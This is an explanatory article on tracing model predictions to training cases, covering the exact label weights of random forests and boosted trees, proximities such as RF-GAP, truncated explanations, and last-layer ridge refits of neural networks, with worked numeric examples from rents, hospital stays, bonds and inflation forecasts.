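# Tracing predictions to training cases: the exact weights of tree ensembles, and whether neural networks and language models can have them

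## Trees, neural networks and three meanings of "responsible for a prediction"

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's output back to the examples the model learned from. Each example, or training case, consists of some inputs and a label, which is the value the model is meant to predict. In a model of rents, the inputs might be a flat's floor area and location, and the label its monthly rent. When a user gives the trained model the inputs of a new flat (the query), it returns a predicted rent. Attribution aims to find out which of the training flats are responsible for that prediction, and to what degree.

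In the 1970s, statisticians could compute how far each data point pulls a fitted line towards itself. The task is much harder for larger models. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that working out one case's exact effect on a neural network with several layers can be NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly for every network.

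### How trees and forests learn

A regression tree sorts the training cases into groups and predicts the average label of a group. Biau and Scornet (2015) describe the standard procedure in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*. It starts with all the cases in one cell and tries every possible cut on every input variable, at each position between two neighbouring cases. For each cut, it adds up the squared differences between each label and the average label on the same side of the cut. The cut with the smallest total divides the cell in two, and the procedure repeats within each new cell. It stops when a cell holds too few cases to divide further; in regression, the default threshold in a widely used R package is five. The final cells are called leaves, and the prediction for a query is the average label of the training cases in the leaf it falls into.

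A tree might be trained on four flats of 30, 40, 80 and 90 square metres that rent for 500, 600, 1,300 and 1,400 a month. The squared errors around the average rent of 950 sum to 650,000. A split between the second and third flats reduces the sum to 10,000, while either of the other two splits leaves 380,000. The tree therefore splits at 60 square metres, halfway between 40 and 80. If it stops there, its prediction for a flat of 84 square metres is 1,350, the average rent of the two large flats.

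The labels determine where the cuts go and provide the numbers that each leaf averages. It is easy to account exactly for their role in the averages and forget that they also affect the cuts.

A random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, averages the predictions of many such trees, 500 by default in the same R package. Each tree gets its own random draw of training cases. The draw is often made with replacement, and then some cases appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. At each cut, the procedure considers only a random subset of the input variables. Since every tree outputs an average of training labels, the forest's prediction is a weighted average of those labels. Gradient boosting, the other common way to combine trees, grows them one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier trees.

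### How neural networks and language models learn

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of parameters. The hidden layers turn an input into a list of numbers, the learned features, and the last layer combines these into a prediction.

Training usually means gradient descent. The parameters start at more or less arbitrary values. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of training cases, measures the model's error on them with a loss function, and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way:

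new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

Every case in the batch changes the same parameters, and each change depends on the parameter values that earlier changes produced. A case that the model already predicts well may change them very little, although it might have changed them a great deal at the start of training. The trained network has no equivalent of a leaf's list of members. *Traceprop* (2026) points out that the training loop computes a gradient for each case and then discards it, and proposes logging compressed versions of these gradients during training.

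A language model is a neural network whose input is text and whose label is the next token (a word or piece of a word). A document of a thousand tokens yields nearly a thousand training cases, one for each position. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the model again.

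With language models, it is less obvious what should count as a case. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that attribute outputs to single tokens, whole samples, groups of samples and entire domains of data. Scores for separate tokens are of little use to a novelist who wants to know whether a model drew on a particular book, unless those scores can be added up.

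### Why people trace outputs to training data

One reason to trace a wrong prediction to the training cases behind it is to check whether bad data caused the error. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that even carefully curated datasets contain wrong labels, and that attackers can plant cases to cause particular errors.

People deciding whether to rely on a prediction may also need to know which training cases led to it. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who wants to see which training data led a model to a diagnosis, to check that the diagnosis is sensible. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2024) does something similar with economic forecasts. The models it examines all predicted too little inflation for the third quarter of 2020, in some cases −5% against an actual 4.5%. The forecasts relied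 heavily on data from the Great Recession, above all from the end of 2008, when oil prices had also dropped sharply. An analyst who can see this can judge whether that period is a good comparison for 2020.

Isidore (2026), in *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music*, reports on disputes over who should be paid for AI-generated songs, and how. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs* mentions the idea of paying data suppliers in proportion to their influence on a model's outputs. That would give suppliers a reason to inflate their scores. Researchers have rarely considered this threat, according to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026). Such payments would also rely heavily on the scores, and *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which concerns a common type of image generator, warns that attribution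 scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

### Three meanings of responsibility

In *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018) note that "influence" is partly an intuitive notion without a rigorous definition, so measuring it requires choosing a proxy. Three proxies matter here, and an ordinary average is enough to show how they differ.

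Suppose four earlier patients stayed in hospital for 0, 3, 6 and 15 days, and a model predicts the average, 6 days, for a new patient.

| Patient's stay (label) | Share in the sum | Label sensitivity | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0 | 0.25 | +2 |
| 3 days | 0.75 | 0.25 | +1 |
| 6 days | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 15 days | 3.75 | 0.25 | −3 |

A case's share in the sum is the amount its label adds to the prediction, which is its weight (here one quarter) times the label. The four shares add up to 6. Label sensitivity is how much the prediction changes when one training label changes. Here, an extra day on any patient's stay raises the average by a quarter of a day. The removal effect is how much deleting the case and retraining the model changes the prediction. For an average, retraining means averaging the other three patients' stays.

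The columns differ widely. The patient with a stay of 0 days adds nothing to the sum, but deleting that patient moves the prediction by two days. The six-day patient adds a day and a half, but deleting that patient doesn't change the prediction. Shares also depend on where the scale starts. If the hospital counted the day of admission as a full day, every label and the prediction would rise by one day and every share by a quarter of a day, while the other two columns would stay the same. For that reason, the weight is usually more informative than the share.

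In this example, the weight equals the label sensitivity. This holds whenever a prediction is linear in the labels, meaning that it is a sum of labels times weights that do not depend on the labels. Geertsema and Lu (2023) define the attributions in *AXIL*, a method for gradient-boosted trees, as label sensitivities of this kind and state that these are not leave-one-out or retraining effects.

Linear regression shows why the distinction matters. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, call the sensitivity of a fitted value to its own label its leverage, h, and observe that it does not depend on the label's value. Deleting the case changes its fitted value by h × r / (1 − h), where r is the residual, the gap between the label and the fitted value. For the hospital average, h is one quarter and the fifteen-day patient has a residual of 9, so the formula gives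 the 3 days in the table.

Hoaglin and Welsch applied this to data on the strength of ten wooden beams. Beams 1 and 3 have almost identical leverage, 0.418 and 0.417. Deleting beam 1 shifts its fitted strength by 0.319, but the same formula gives a shift of only about 0.03 for beam 3, because that beam's strength is close to what the model predicts. The two beams therefore have nearly equal label sensitivity but very different removal effects.

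For larger models, the direct way to measure removal effects is leave-one-out, which means deleting one case, retraining, comparing the results, and repeating this for each case. Hammoudeh and Lowd define the effect as the loss on the query without the case minus the loss with it, so a positive value means that training on the case lowered the loss. Computing the values for all n cases takes n + 1 training runs, and usually more, because two runs on identical data can give different predictions. Halving the uncertainty about one case takes roughly four times as many runs. Because this requires so much computation, researchers use influence functions, which estimate the removal effect without retraining.

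Even an exact removal effect can be misread. If a dataset contains two copies of a photograph, deleting one may change nothing because the other remains. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related cases often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recently developed a way to remove training examples from image generators. According to WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, they concluded that for models trained on large datasets, there may often be no answer to whose work went into a picture. That may be right if going into a picture means having a removal effect. But a removal effect of zero does not by itself prove that a case played no part, since the six-day patient also has a removal effect of zero and still supplies a quarter of the average.

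### Holding the structure fixed

Unlike an average, a tree or neural network has a structure, the tree's cuts or the network's features, that it learns from the same training data to which its predictions are traced. The fixed-structure assumption is that these cuts or features stay the same when labels or cases change.

Sharchilev and colleagues justify the assumption that a tree's cuts stay fixed by noting that a small change in the data shifts the leaf values smoothly, while the cuts either stay the same or jump. One of their methods therefore estimates the effect of removing a case by taking it out of its leaves and recomputing the leaf values, without changing any cuts. Geertsema and Lu make the same assumption about label changes. The assumption can be made for either quantity, so readers need to know whether an "exact" attribution is exact only if the cuts stay fixed.

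Suppose that, of the four flats, the one of 80 square metres had rented for 600 instead of 1,300. With the cut still at 60 square metres, the prediction for the query of 84 falls from 1,350 to 1,000. But a retrained tree would cut at 85, because the remaining squared error there is about 6,700, compared with 325,000 at the old position. The query would then be grouped with the three cheap flats, giving a prediction of about 567. The fixed-structure answer, a fall of 350, is exact for the old tree but less than half the fall of about 783 that retraining would produce.

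### Three views

Researchers and practitioners can draw different conclusions from this. One view is that tree ensembles such as forests have exact attributions that neural networks lack, and Geertsema and Lu prove that exact weights of their kind are impossible for a broad class of networks. Another view is that many networks also have exact weights once their learned features stay fixed, because fitting the last layer is then a form of linear regression. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues supply the mathematics for this view. A third view is that only the effects of retraining count, because people want to know how the model would have behaved if its training data had been different, which is the question *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs* poses.

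## The case for forests: each prediction is a weighted average of training labels

The view that forests have exact attributions rests on an identity that takes only a few lines to derive. Since a tree predicts the average label in the query's leaf, each training case in that leaf has a weight of 1 divided by the size of the leaf, and every other case has a weight of 0. A forest averages the predictions of its trees, so a case's forest weight is the average of its weights in the separate trees:

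forest weight of case i = average over all trees of (1 / size of the query's leaf if case i is in it, otherwise 0)

prediction = weight₁ × label₁ + weight₂ × label₂ + … + weightₙ × labelₙ

No weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1 because they do in every tree. The weights differ from query to query because different queries fall into different leaves.

### Six cases and two trees

Suppose six training cases have a single input, x, with values from 1 to 6, and their labels are 0, 0, 8, 15, 15 and 15. A forest of two trees predicts the label at x = 3.2. Tree A cuts at 2.5, so its leaves are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Tree B cuts at 3.5, so its leaves are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The query shares a leaf with cases 3 to 6 in tree A and with cases 1 to 3 in tree B.

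| Case (x) | Label | Weight in tree A | Weight in tree B | Forest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 7/24 |
| 4 | 15 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 15 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 6 | 15 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Prediction** | | 13.25 | 2.67 | 7.96 |

Case 3 has the largest weight because it is the only one that shares the query's leaf in both trees. Cases 1 and 2, whose labels are 0, together have a third of the weight and lower the prediction considerably. As long as the cuts stay fixed, each weight is also the amount the prediction would rise if that case's label rose by 1, so raising case 3's label from 8 to 9 would raise the prediction by 7/24.

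The example leaves out the bootstrap sample, the random draw of training cases that each tree usually learns from. These draws can also give two trees different cuts when there is only one input. With all six cases, the cut at 2.5 leaves a squared error of 36.75 and the cut at 3.5 leaves 42.67, so the procedure would choose 2.5. But if tree B's draw contains case 3 twice, case 2 not at all and the others once, the cut at 3.5 is better. The query's leaf in tree B then holds the labels 0, 8 and 8, which average 5.33. Case 3 has two thirds of the weight in that tree and case 2 has none. If tree A still uses every case once, the forest weights become 1/6, 0, 11/24, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8, and the prediction is 9.29.

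For such forests, the weight within a tree has to be the number of copies of the case in the leaf divided by the total number of copies there. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (Boström, 2023) uses this formula. An older version, in *Quantile Regression Forests* (Meinshausen, 2006), counts each original training case in the leaf once, whether or not the tree's draw included it. In the example, that version gives 7.96, while a standard forest would predict 9.29. Comparing the weighted sum of the labels with the forest's output reveals this kind of mismatch. Boström made this comparison after modifying a standard Python package, and the predictions were identical. *Tree-based weights*, a guide to the forest package adaXT, includes a few lines of code that print the two sets of numbers side by side.

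### Forests as nearest-neighbour methods

A nearest-neighbour method also computes a weighted average of training labels. The simplest version finds the k training cases closest to the query and averages their labels. A forest learns from the data what counts as close, whereas the user of this simple method has to decide it in advance, for instance by choosing how many square metres of floor area count as much as one kilometre of distance from the centre.

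Lin and Jeon (2006), in *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors*, made the connection precise with the idea of a potential nearest neighbour. A training case is a k-potential nearest neighbour of the query if the box with those two points at opposite corners, and sides parallel to the axes, contains at most k training cases, including that one. Each leaf of a tree is also a box with sides parallel to the axes, because every cut is a threshold on one input. A leaf that contains both the query and the case must therefore contain the whole box between them. If no leaf holds more than k cases, only k-potential nearest neighbours can share a leaf with the query, wherever the cuts fall. In the six-case data, a forest with one case per leaf and no bootstrap could give weight only to cases 3 and 4, because case 3 or case 4 lies between the query and each of the others.

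The positions of the inputs thus determine which training cases can receive weight, and the cuts determine how the weight is divided among them. Lin and Jeon show that when the cuts depend on the labels, the weights reflect how important each input is near the query. If rents near the query depend on floor area and hardly at all on storey, the trees will mostly cut on floor area. Their leaves will cover a narrow range of floor areas and a wide range of storeys, so a flat of similar size ten storeys higher can have a large weight.

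Lin and Jeon left the bootstrap out of this result. Fernández-González, Bielza and Larrañaga (2019), in *Random Forests for Regression as a Weighted Sum of k-Potential Nearest Neighbors*, put it back. A distant case can become a candidate when a tree's draw happens to omit all the cases that stand between it and the query. For trees with one case per leaf, the probability of this is an upper limit on the case's forest weight, whatever rule chooses the cuts. If the box between the query and the case contains r of the n training cases, counting the case itself, the limit is

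(1 − (r − 1)/n)ⁿ − (1 − r/n)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that a draw misses the other r − 1 cases, and the second, which is subtracted, is the probability that it misses this case as well. In a large training set, the limit is about 63% for a case with no others in the box between it and the query, 23% with one other, 9% with two and below 0.01% with nine. The weight of a case in such a forest can therefore be large only if few other cases lie between it and the query.

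There can still be many candidates. Biau and Devroye (2010), in *On the layered nearest neighbour estimate, the bagged nearest neighbour estimate*, studied the case of k = 1, where the box contains no training case but the one at its corner. For n cases with d inputs, they proved that the expected number of such neighbours grows like

2ᵈ × (log n)ᵈ⁻¹ / (d − 1)!

if the inputs have a reasonably smooth distribution. With 10,000 training cases, this comes to about 37 for two inputs and about 340 for three. Biau and Devroye also point out that the weights are independent of the labels only if the procedure ignores the labels when it chooses the cuts, for example by cutting at random.

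Statisticians call a method a smoother if its predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. A smoother is linear if the weights do not depend on the labels, as in nearest-neighbour averages and linear regression. In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) call forests adaptive smoothers, because the labels help to choose the cuts and so affect the weights. They warn that the classical formulas for the influence of a single training case do not apply directly to forests.

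They also explain why the number of cases behind a prediction varies from one query to the next. Suppose two training cases have different labels and differ in both of their inputs. A cut on either input separates them equally well, so the procedure picks one at random for each tree. Close to either case, all the trees predict that case's label. Where one input resembles the first case and the other resembles the second, the trees disagree and the forest averages the two labels. The forest therefore behaves like one-nearest-neighbour near its training data and like two-nearest-neighbour further away.

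Meinshausen used the weights to estimate the whole distribution of a query's label, not only its average. The estimated probability that the label is at most y is the total weight of the training cases whose labels are at most y. For the query at 3.2 in the six-case data (without the bootstrap), the estimated probability is 33% for a label of 0, 29% for 8 and 37.5% for 15. The forest's prediction of 7.96 does not show this spread. Meinshausen's method, the quantile regression forest, grows the same trees as an ordinary forest but stores every label in each leaf instead of only the average. Using it on data about ozone levels, Meinshausen found that some days are up to five times easier to predict than others.

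### Proximities and what RF-GAP corrects

Forest software has long offered another number, the proximity, which is easy to mistake for a weight but ignores the size of the leaf. Breiman defined the proximity of two cases as the proportion of trees in which they share a leaf. Analysts use proximities to fill in missing values, find outliers and draw maps of a dataset. In the six-case example, the query's proximity is 1 to case 3 and 1/2 to each of the others. Cases 1 and 6 therefore have the same proximity, although case 1 is one of three cases in its leaf and case 6 is one of four. Rescaled to sum to 1, the proximities give a prediction of 8.71 instead of 7.96.

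In *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022) identify another problem with Breiman's proximities, this time between two training cases. His definition uses all the trees, including those that learned from the two cases. A classification tree usually keeps splitting until each leaf contains a single class, so two cases of different classes can never share a leaf in a tree that learned from both. This exaggerates how well the forest separates the classes in cases it has not learned from. On a standard dataset of sonar signals, the forest misclassified nearly 16% of cases when it used only trees that had not learned from them, yet a map based on Breiman's proximities showed the two classes as almost perfectly separable.

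Their replacement, RF-GAP, makes two changes. To find the proximities of a training case, it uses only the trees whose draw left that case out, so the case is treated like a new query. It then divides by the number of drawn cases in the leaf. The resulting proximities sum to 1, and Rhodes and colleagues prove that weighting the labels by them and adding up the results gives exactly the forest's prediction for the left-out case. For a query outside the training data, every tree qualifies, so the RF-GAP proximities are the forest weights.

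They tested this on 19 public datasets. On one about diabetes, the forest's error on left-out cases was 24.3%. Predictions based on RF-GAP had an error that differed from this by 0.2 percentage points, which they attributed to random tie-breaking. For predictions based on Breiman's proximities, the difference was 14.8 points.

The proof for classification depends on how the trees are combined. In the forests that Rhodes and colleagues consider, each tree casts one vote for the majority class in its leaf. If a leaf holds three cases of one class and two of another, the two have no effect on the vote but still receive weight. The vote and the weighted average are therefore guaranteed to agree only if every leaf contains a single class, which the proof assumes. Boström's version doesn't need this assumption because each tree outputs the proportions of the classes in its leaf. Each training label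 is then 1 for the case's own class and 0 for every other class, and the forest's predicted probability for a class is the total weight of the training cases in that class.

Aumon, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels*, show that most proximities in the literature share one structure. For each tree in which two cases share a leaf, they multiply a number that depends on one case by a number that depends on the other, then add up the products. Breiman's proximity uses the same pair of numbers for every case. RF-GAP uses different numbers for the case being predicted and the case that contributes to the prediction, so the weight of case 5 in the prediction for case 9 can differ from the weight of case 9 in the prediction for case 5.

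The same structure makes the weights fast to compute. Comparing every pair of cases in every tree takes time proportional to the square of the number of cases. Aumon and colleagues instead list the leaf each case falls into in each tree, and do calculations only for pairs that share at least one leaf. Under normal settings, the computing time grows almost in proportion to the number of cases. They computed exact proximities for datasets with hundreds of thousands of cases on ordinary processors.

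### The advocates' argument

As Boström notes, a person can read a single tree by following the path from the first cut to the leaf, but a forest has several hundred paths, which often lead to conflicting predictions. Many methods for explaining forests therefore replace the forest with simpler rules that behave similarly. Boström instead explains a prediction using the training cases with non-zero weights and their labels, which together reproduce the forest's prediction exactly. Boström calls this perfect fidelity. These cases can also help when the inputs mean little to a person. In Boström's chemical data, each compound's input is a string of 1,024 zeros and ones. A chemist can learn little from a score for the 312th digit but can look at the structures of the compounds with the most weight.

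Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2023), writing from a finance perspective in *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*, argue that a random forest can be written exactly as a nearest-neighbour model whose weights vary with the query. They therefore see attribution to training cases as the natural partner of SHAP, a popular method that divides the difference between a prediction and the average label among the input variables. If a forest predicts a high bond return, SHAP might attribute the prediction to the bond's rating and maturity, while the forest weights attribute it to particular past trades.

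Rosaler and colleagues trained a forest to estimate the prices of US corporate bonds, many of which trade less than once a day. It learned from trades between August 2022 and April 2023, with 18 inputs per trade, and over the following three months its error was about 9% lower than that of a simpler estimate. To judge which predictions to trust, they averaged the forest's errors on the training trades, weighting each error by that trade's weight in the prediction. This weighted error was 36.67 for one prediction that was badly wrong and 7.23 for one that was close, compared with an average of 18.27 for the whole training set. Across the test data, the forest's actual error tended to rise with the weighted error.

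SHAP cannot give this kind of warning, because it divides up the prediction without comparing any prediction with a true label. One weakness of the score is that it uses the forest's errors on trades it was trained on, which are usually smaller than its errors on new trades. Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, avoid this by measuring each training case's error using only the trees trained without it. They build a range around each prediction from the errors of the training cases nearest to the query. On 35 datasets, about 200 of these nearest cases were generally enough for the ranges to contain the true label as often as intended, and the ranges were usually narrower than those based on the errors of all training cases.

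As long as the leaves stay fixed, a forest's weights give its exact prediction whatever the labels are. Raising one label by 1 changes the prediction by exactly that case's weight, so no other set of weights can be right for all possible labels. Other weights can match a single prediction without explaining it, as a weight of about 0.53 on case 4 and 0.47 on case 1 would in the six-case example, where they also give 7.96. Finding the forest's weights requires no retraining, sampling or approximation. But they describe only the averaging, not how the labels affected the placement of the cuts or how deleting a case would change the prediction. Boosted trees also have weights of this kind, but some are negative, which makes them harder to read as shares of a prediction.

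### Can a person read the result?

An exact list of training cases is of little use if it has a thousand entries. Boström seems to have been the first to count how many cases have a non-zero weight in a typical prediction. The main test used 4,200 chemical compounds, each labeled with a measure of how it divides between water and an oily solvent.

| Forest | Cases with weight, on average | Prediction error |
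|---|---|---|
| 100 trees | 53.6 | 0.852 |
| 500 trees | 167.4 | 0.846 |
| 1,500 trees | 322.5 | 0.844 |
| At least 30 cases per leaf | 978.3 | 0.992 |

With one case in each leaf, 100 trees can give weight to at most 100 different cases. The average is about 54 because different trees often give weight to the same case. Going from 100 to 1,500 trees makes the list of weighted cases six times as long and barely improves the predictions. Raising the minimum leaf size to 30 makes the list much longer and the predictions worse, so in this dataset the smaller leaves gave both a shorter list and better predictions.

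More training data shortened the list slightly, from an average of 61.7 cases with 500 training compounds to 54.1 with 3,500, presumably because the trees agree more often when a close match is available. The lists were much longer for classification. In Boström's test, where the forest had to predict only whether a compound's value was above or below the average, a prediction by 100 trees drew on 566 cases, and one by 1,500 trees drew on 2,050. A tree stops splitting once a leaf contains a single class, and with only two classes that can happen while the leaf is still large.

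Rosaler and colleagues asked how many of the largest weights are needed to come close to the forest's prediction. For their bond prices, it took about 500 of the 7,500 training trades, far more than a trader could look through before deciding on a price.

Boström's remedy is to keep only the cases with the largest weights, rescale their weights to sum to 1, and predict from those cases alone. For the compounds, a forest with 500 trees and longer input strings gave weight to 137.5 cases on average and had an error of 0.796. The 15 cases with the largest weights gave the same error, and the top 50 reduced it slightly, to 0.788. With five cases, it rose to 0.822. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, the full forest used 5,847 training images per prediction and was right 97.2% of the time. Using only the top ten images raised this to 97.4%.

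Showing a user the top ten images would not explain what the full forest predicted, because those images held only 4.8% of the weight on average. The other 95% was spread over thousands of images. Truncation produces a different model that is about as accurate. Ten images explain its predictions exactly, because it uses no others, but it can disagree with the original forest on any particular query. In the six-case data, keeping the three largest weights leaves cases 1, 2 and 3, with rescaled weights of 4/15, 4/15 and 7/15. The prediction falls from 7.96 to 3.73, because the three dropped cases all had a label of 15 and together held 37.5% of the weight, though each had a small weight. An organisation that wants to give people the short explanation therefore has to use the truncated model to make its decisions.

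Koster and Krüger (2024), in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, applied the same remedy to a German household survey. For a 47-year-old man who lived alone and worked full-time in finance, the full forest predicted a salary of €84,705 from 171 weighted cases. The five largest weights summed to 0.47, and the truncated forest, using only those five cases, predicted €84,184. His actual salary was €83,279. All five cases were men in their forties who lived alone and worked in the same sector, with salaries between €51,608 and €100,433. From these five cases, a reader can quickly see why the forest made this prediction and how uncertain it is.

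The example is more favourable than most. Three of the five cases were the same man in earlier years of the survey, so their labels were his own past salaries. Koster and Krüger also tested 18 other datasets, and the top five cases held at least 47% of the weight on average in only one of them. The typical figure was about a fifth. For delays on Zurich's public transport, with 765,180 training cases, it was 2.4%.

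They also measured how truncation affects accuracy. The figures below are medians across the 18 datasets, compared with the full forest. The last column uses a standard score for how well a forecast distribution matches what happened (lower is better).

| Cases kept | Change in squared error | Change in distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +22% | +25% |
| 5 | +12% | +14% |
| 10 | +2% | +5% |
| 20 | −2% | 0% |
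| 50 | −5% | −2% |

Ten to twenty cases are therefore usually enough to match the forest, and a patient person could read a list of that length. However, results for individual datasets can differ widely from the medians. Keeping three cases raised the squared error by 61% on one dataset and lowered it by 31% on another.

Koster and Krüger use a simplified mathematical model to explain how discarding information can improve a forecast. If the forest estimates the large weights well and the many small ones badly, dropping the small ones removes mostly noise. Dropping them makes the forecast worse if they are accurate. Truncation also works poorly when the inputs are weak predictors of the label, as with the Zurich delays, because the best forecast is then close to a plain average over all the training data, which a short list of cases can't replace.

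Boström shows an image of a 7 that a truncated forest misclassified as a 2, next to the five training images that produced the mistake. Boström suggests that a user could inspect these images to judge whether the prediction is reliable, but leaves it to future research to test whether users can do this in practical tasks.

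## The case for parity: neural networks have the same weights once their features are held fixed

A forest's weights are exact only while its cuts stay fixed. The case for parity is that we should also be allowed to hold a neural network's learned features fixed. The argument starts from ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

### Weights from ridge regression

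With a single feature and no intercept, ridge regression chooses the slope b that minimises

sum of (label − b × feature)² + penalty × b²

and the solution is

b = sum of (feature × label) / (sum of feature² + penalty)

Suppose two training cases have features 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 5, and the penalty is 1. The slope is (2 + 10) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 2, so the prediction for a query with feature 3 is 6. The labels appear only in the numerator, which means that the prediction splits into one term per training case:

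weight of a case = query's feature × case's feature / (sum of feature² + penalty)

The weights are 3/6 = 0.5 and 6/6 = 1.0, which give the prediction 0.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 5 = 6. Each weight is also the prediction's sensitivity to that case's label, as in a forest whose cuts stay fixed.

Unlike forest weights, ridge weights don't have to sum to 1. Here they sum to 1.5 because the query lies beyond both training cases and the line extrapolates. A forest trained on these two cases could never predict more than 5. Ridge weights can also be negative. For a query with feature −3, they are −0.5 and −1.0, so raising either training label lowers the prediction.

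With many features, the same calculation needs matrices. Let X be a table with one row per training case and one column per feature, x the query's row of features, y the list of labels, λ the penalty and I the identity matrix. Then

prediction = x(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy = xXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

The two expressions give the same number. The left one is the usual form, where everything after x is a list of coefficients, one per feature. The right one is the dual form, where everything before y is a list of weights, one per training case. In the dual form, xXᵀ contains the similarity of the query to each training case, computed by multiplying their matching features and adding the products. The inverted matrix corrects for similarities among the training cases. In the example, xXᵀ is (3, 6), and the correction turns it into the weights (0.5, 1.0).

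Goulet Coulombe and colleagues prefer the dual form because their models use more than 1,700 inputs, many of them strongly correlated, but only about 250 quarters of economic data. It is nearly impossible to interpret 1,700 coefficients, but an economist can plot 250 weights along a time axis and recognise the periods with the largest ones.

### Refitting a network's last layer

The last layer of a network that predicts a quantity is usually linear, meaning it multiplies the learned features by coefficients and adds up the results. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues therefore keep the hidden layers fixed, pass all the training cases and the query through them, and put the resulting features into the ridge formula in place of X and x, which gives one weight per training case. This works for any number or type of hidden layers.

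The refit is necessary because ordinary training doesn't end exactly at a ridge solution. If training continued until the squared error was as low as possible, the last layer would be an ordinary least-squares fit to the features, with no penalty. In practice developers stop earlier, which has much the same effect as a penalty. Suppose gradient descent fits the line in the example, starting from a slope of 0, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss equal to half the squared error summed over the two cases. The slope is 1.2 after one step and 1.8 after two, and with more steps it would approach the least-squares slope of 2.4. Ridge regression with a penalty of 5/3 also gives a slope of 1.8.

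With several features, no single penalty matches early stopping exactly, because gradient descent learns some combinations of features faster than others. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues choose the penalty that brings the refitted network's predictions closest to the original's. They report that the match is always better than 99% and that the search takes less than two seconds on a standard computer.

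The weights are therefore exact for the refitted network and very nearly exact for the original. Anyone who needs exact weights can use the refitted network instead, much as an organisation can make its decisions with a truncated forest. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues leave open whether the refitted network would forecast better or worse than the original.

### Which decades the inflation forecasts drew on

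They applied the method to forecasts of US inflation one quarter ahead, with models trained on data from 1961 to 2019. They compared boosted trees, a plain neural network, ridge regression, and kernel ridge regression, which measures similarity more flexibly than by multiplying features. They also included a "hemisphere" network, which follows economic theory in having separate blocks for expectations, economic slack and commodity prices. The table lists the periods with the most weight at two points in the post-pandemic inflation surge.

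| Model | Forecast for early 2021 | Forecast for the peak in mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | All periods about equally | Both surges of the 1970s, especially late 1973 and late 1978 |
| Plain network | All periods about equally | The same two surges |
| Hemisphere network | The surge of the late 1970s, and the years after 2008 | Both surges, especially 1974 and early 1980 |
| Kernel ridge regression | Both surges of the 1970s | Both surges, especially 1975 and late 1980 |
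| Ridge regression | The 2010s | Not the 1970s |

Inflation in the first quarter of 2021 was 4%. The boosted trees and the plain network predicted roughly the historical average of 3.6%, because they spread their weight almost evenly across the training data, and ridge regression predicted close to 2%. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that an analyst who saw the hemisphere network's weights in mid-2021 would have had quantitative grounds to expect a repeat of the 1970s. This is easier to see in hindsight, since the models disagreed at the time and kernel ridge regression, which relied most heavily on the 1970s, overshot in the first quarter.

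The weights are more convincing as a way to diagnose errors. For the third quarter of 2020, ridge regression and the hemisphere network treated the collapse of early 2020 as the opposite of an inflationary boom. They gave large negative weights to the late 1970s, which turned that period's high inflation into a forecast of falling prices. Both forecasts would have been above zero without those contributions and those from the Great Recession. A forest cannot make this mistake because its weights are never negative. The plain network's weights for the same quarter summed to 3.18, which greatly amplified the low inflation of 2001 and 2009.

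A forecast can be inaccurate even when its sources can be listed. In a 2026 presentation at the European Central Bank, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared the models' errors from 2020 to early 2024 with those of a simple regression on inflation's past values. The plain network's error was 50% larger than the regression's, and the boosted trees' was 20% smaller.

*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) extends the approach to a boosting method that mixes small trees with small linear corrections. When the method alternates between the two on a fixed schedule, each training quarter's weight splits into a linear part, like the weights in regression, and a tree part. For the second quarter of 2009, the model predicted that US unemployment would rise 0.98 points, and it rose 1.03. The preceding four quarters had a combined weight of 0.35, mostly from the linear part, and the four quarters from late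 1974 had 0.24, from both parts. The linear part reflected the tendency of a fast rise to continue, and the trees reflected a resemblance to an earlier recession.

### Classifiers and representer points

The parity argument is harder to make for classification. A network that classifies usually ends with a softmax, which turns one score per class into probabilities that sum to 1, and it trains on the same logarithmic loss as a language model. With this setup, no formula gives the best last layer as a matrix times the labels. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues can still divide a classifier's output among the training cases, but they can't separate the weights from the labels.

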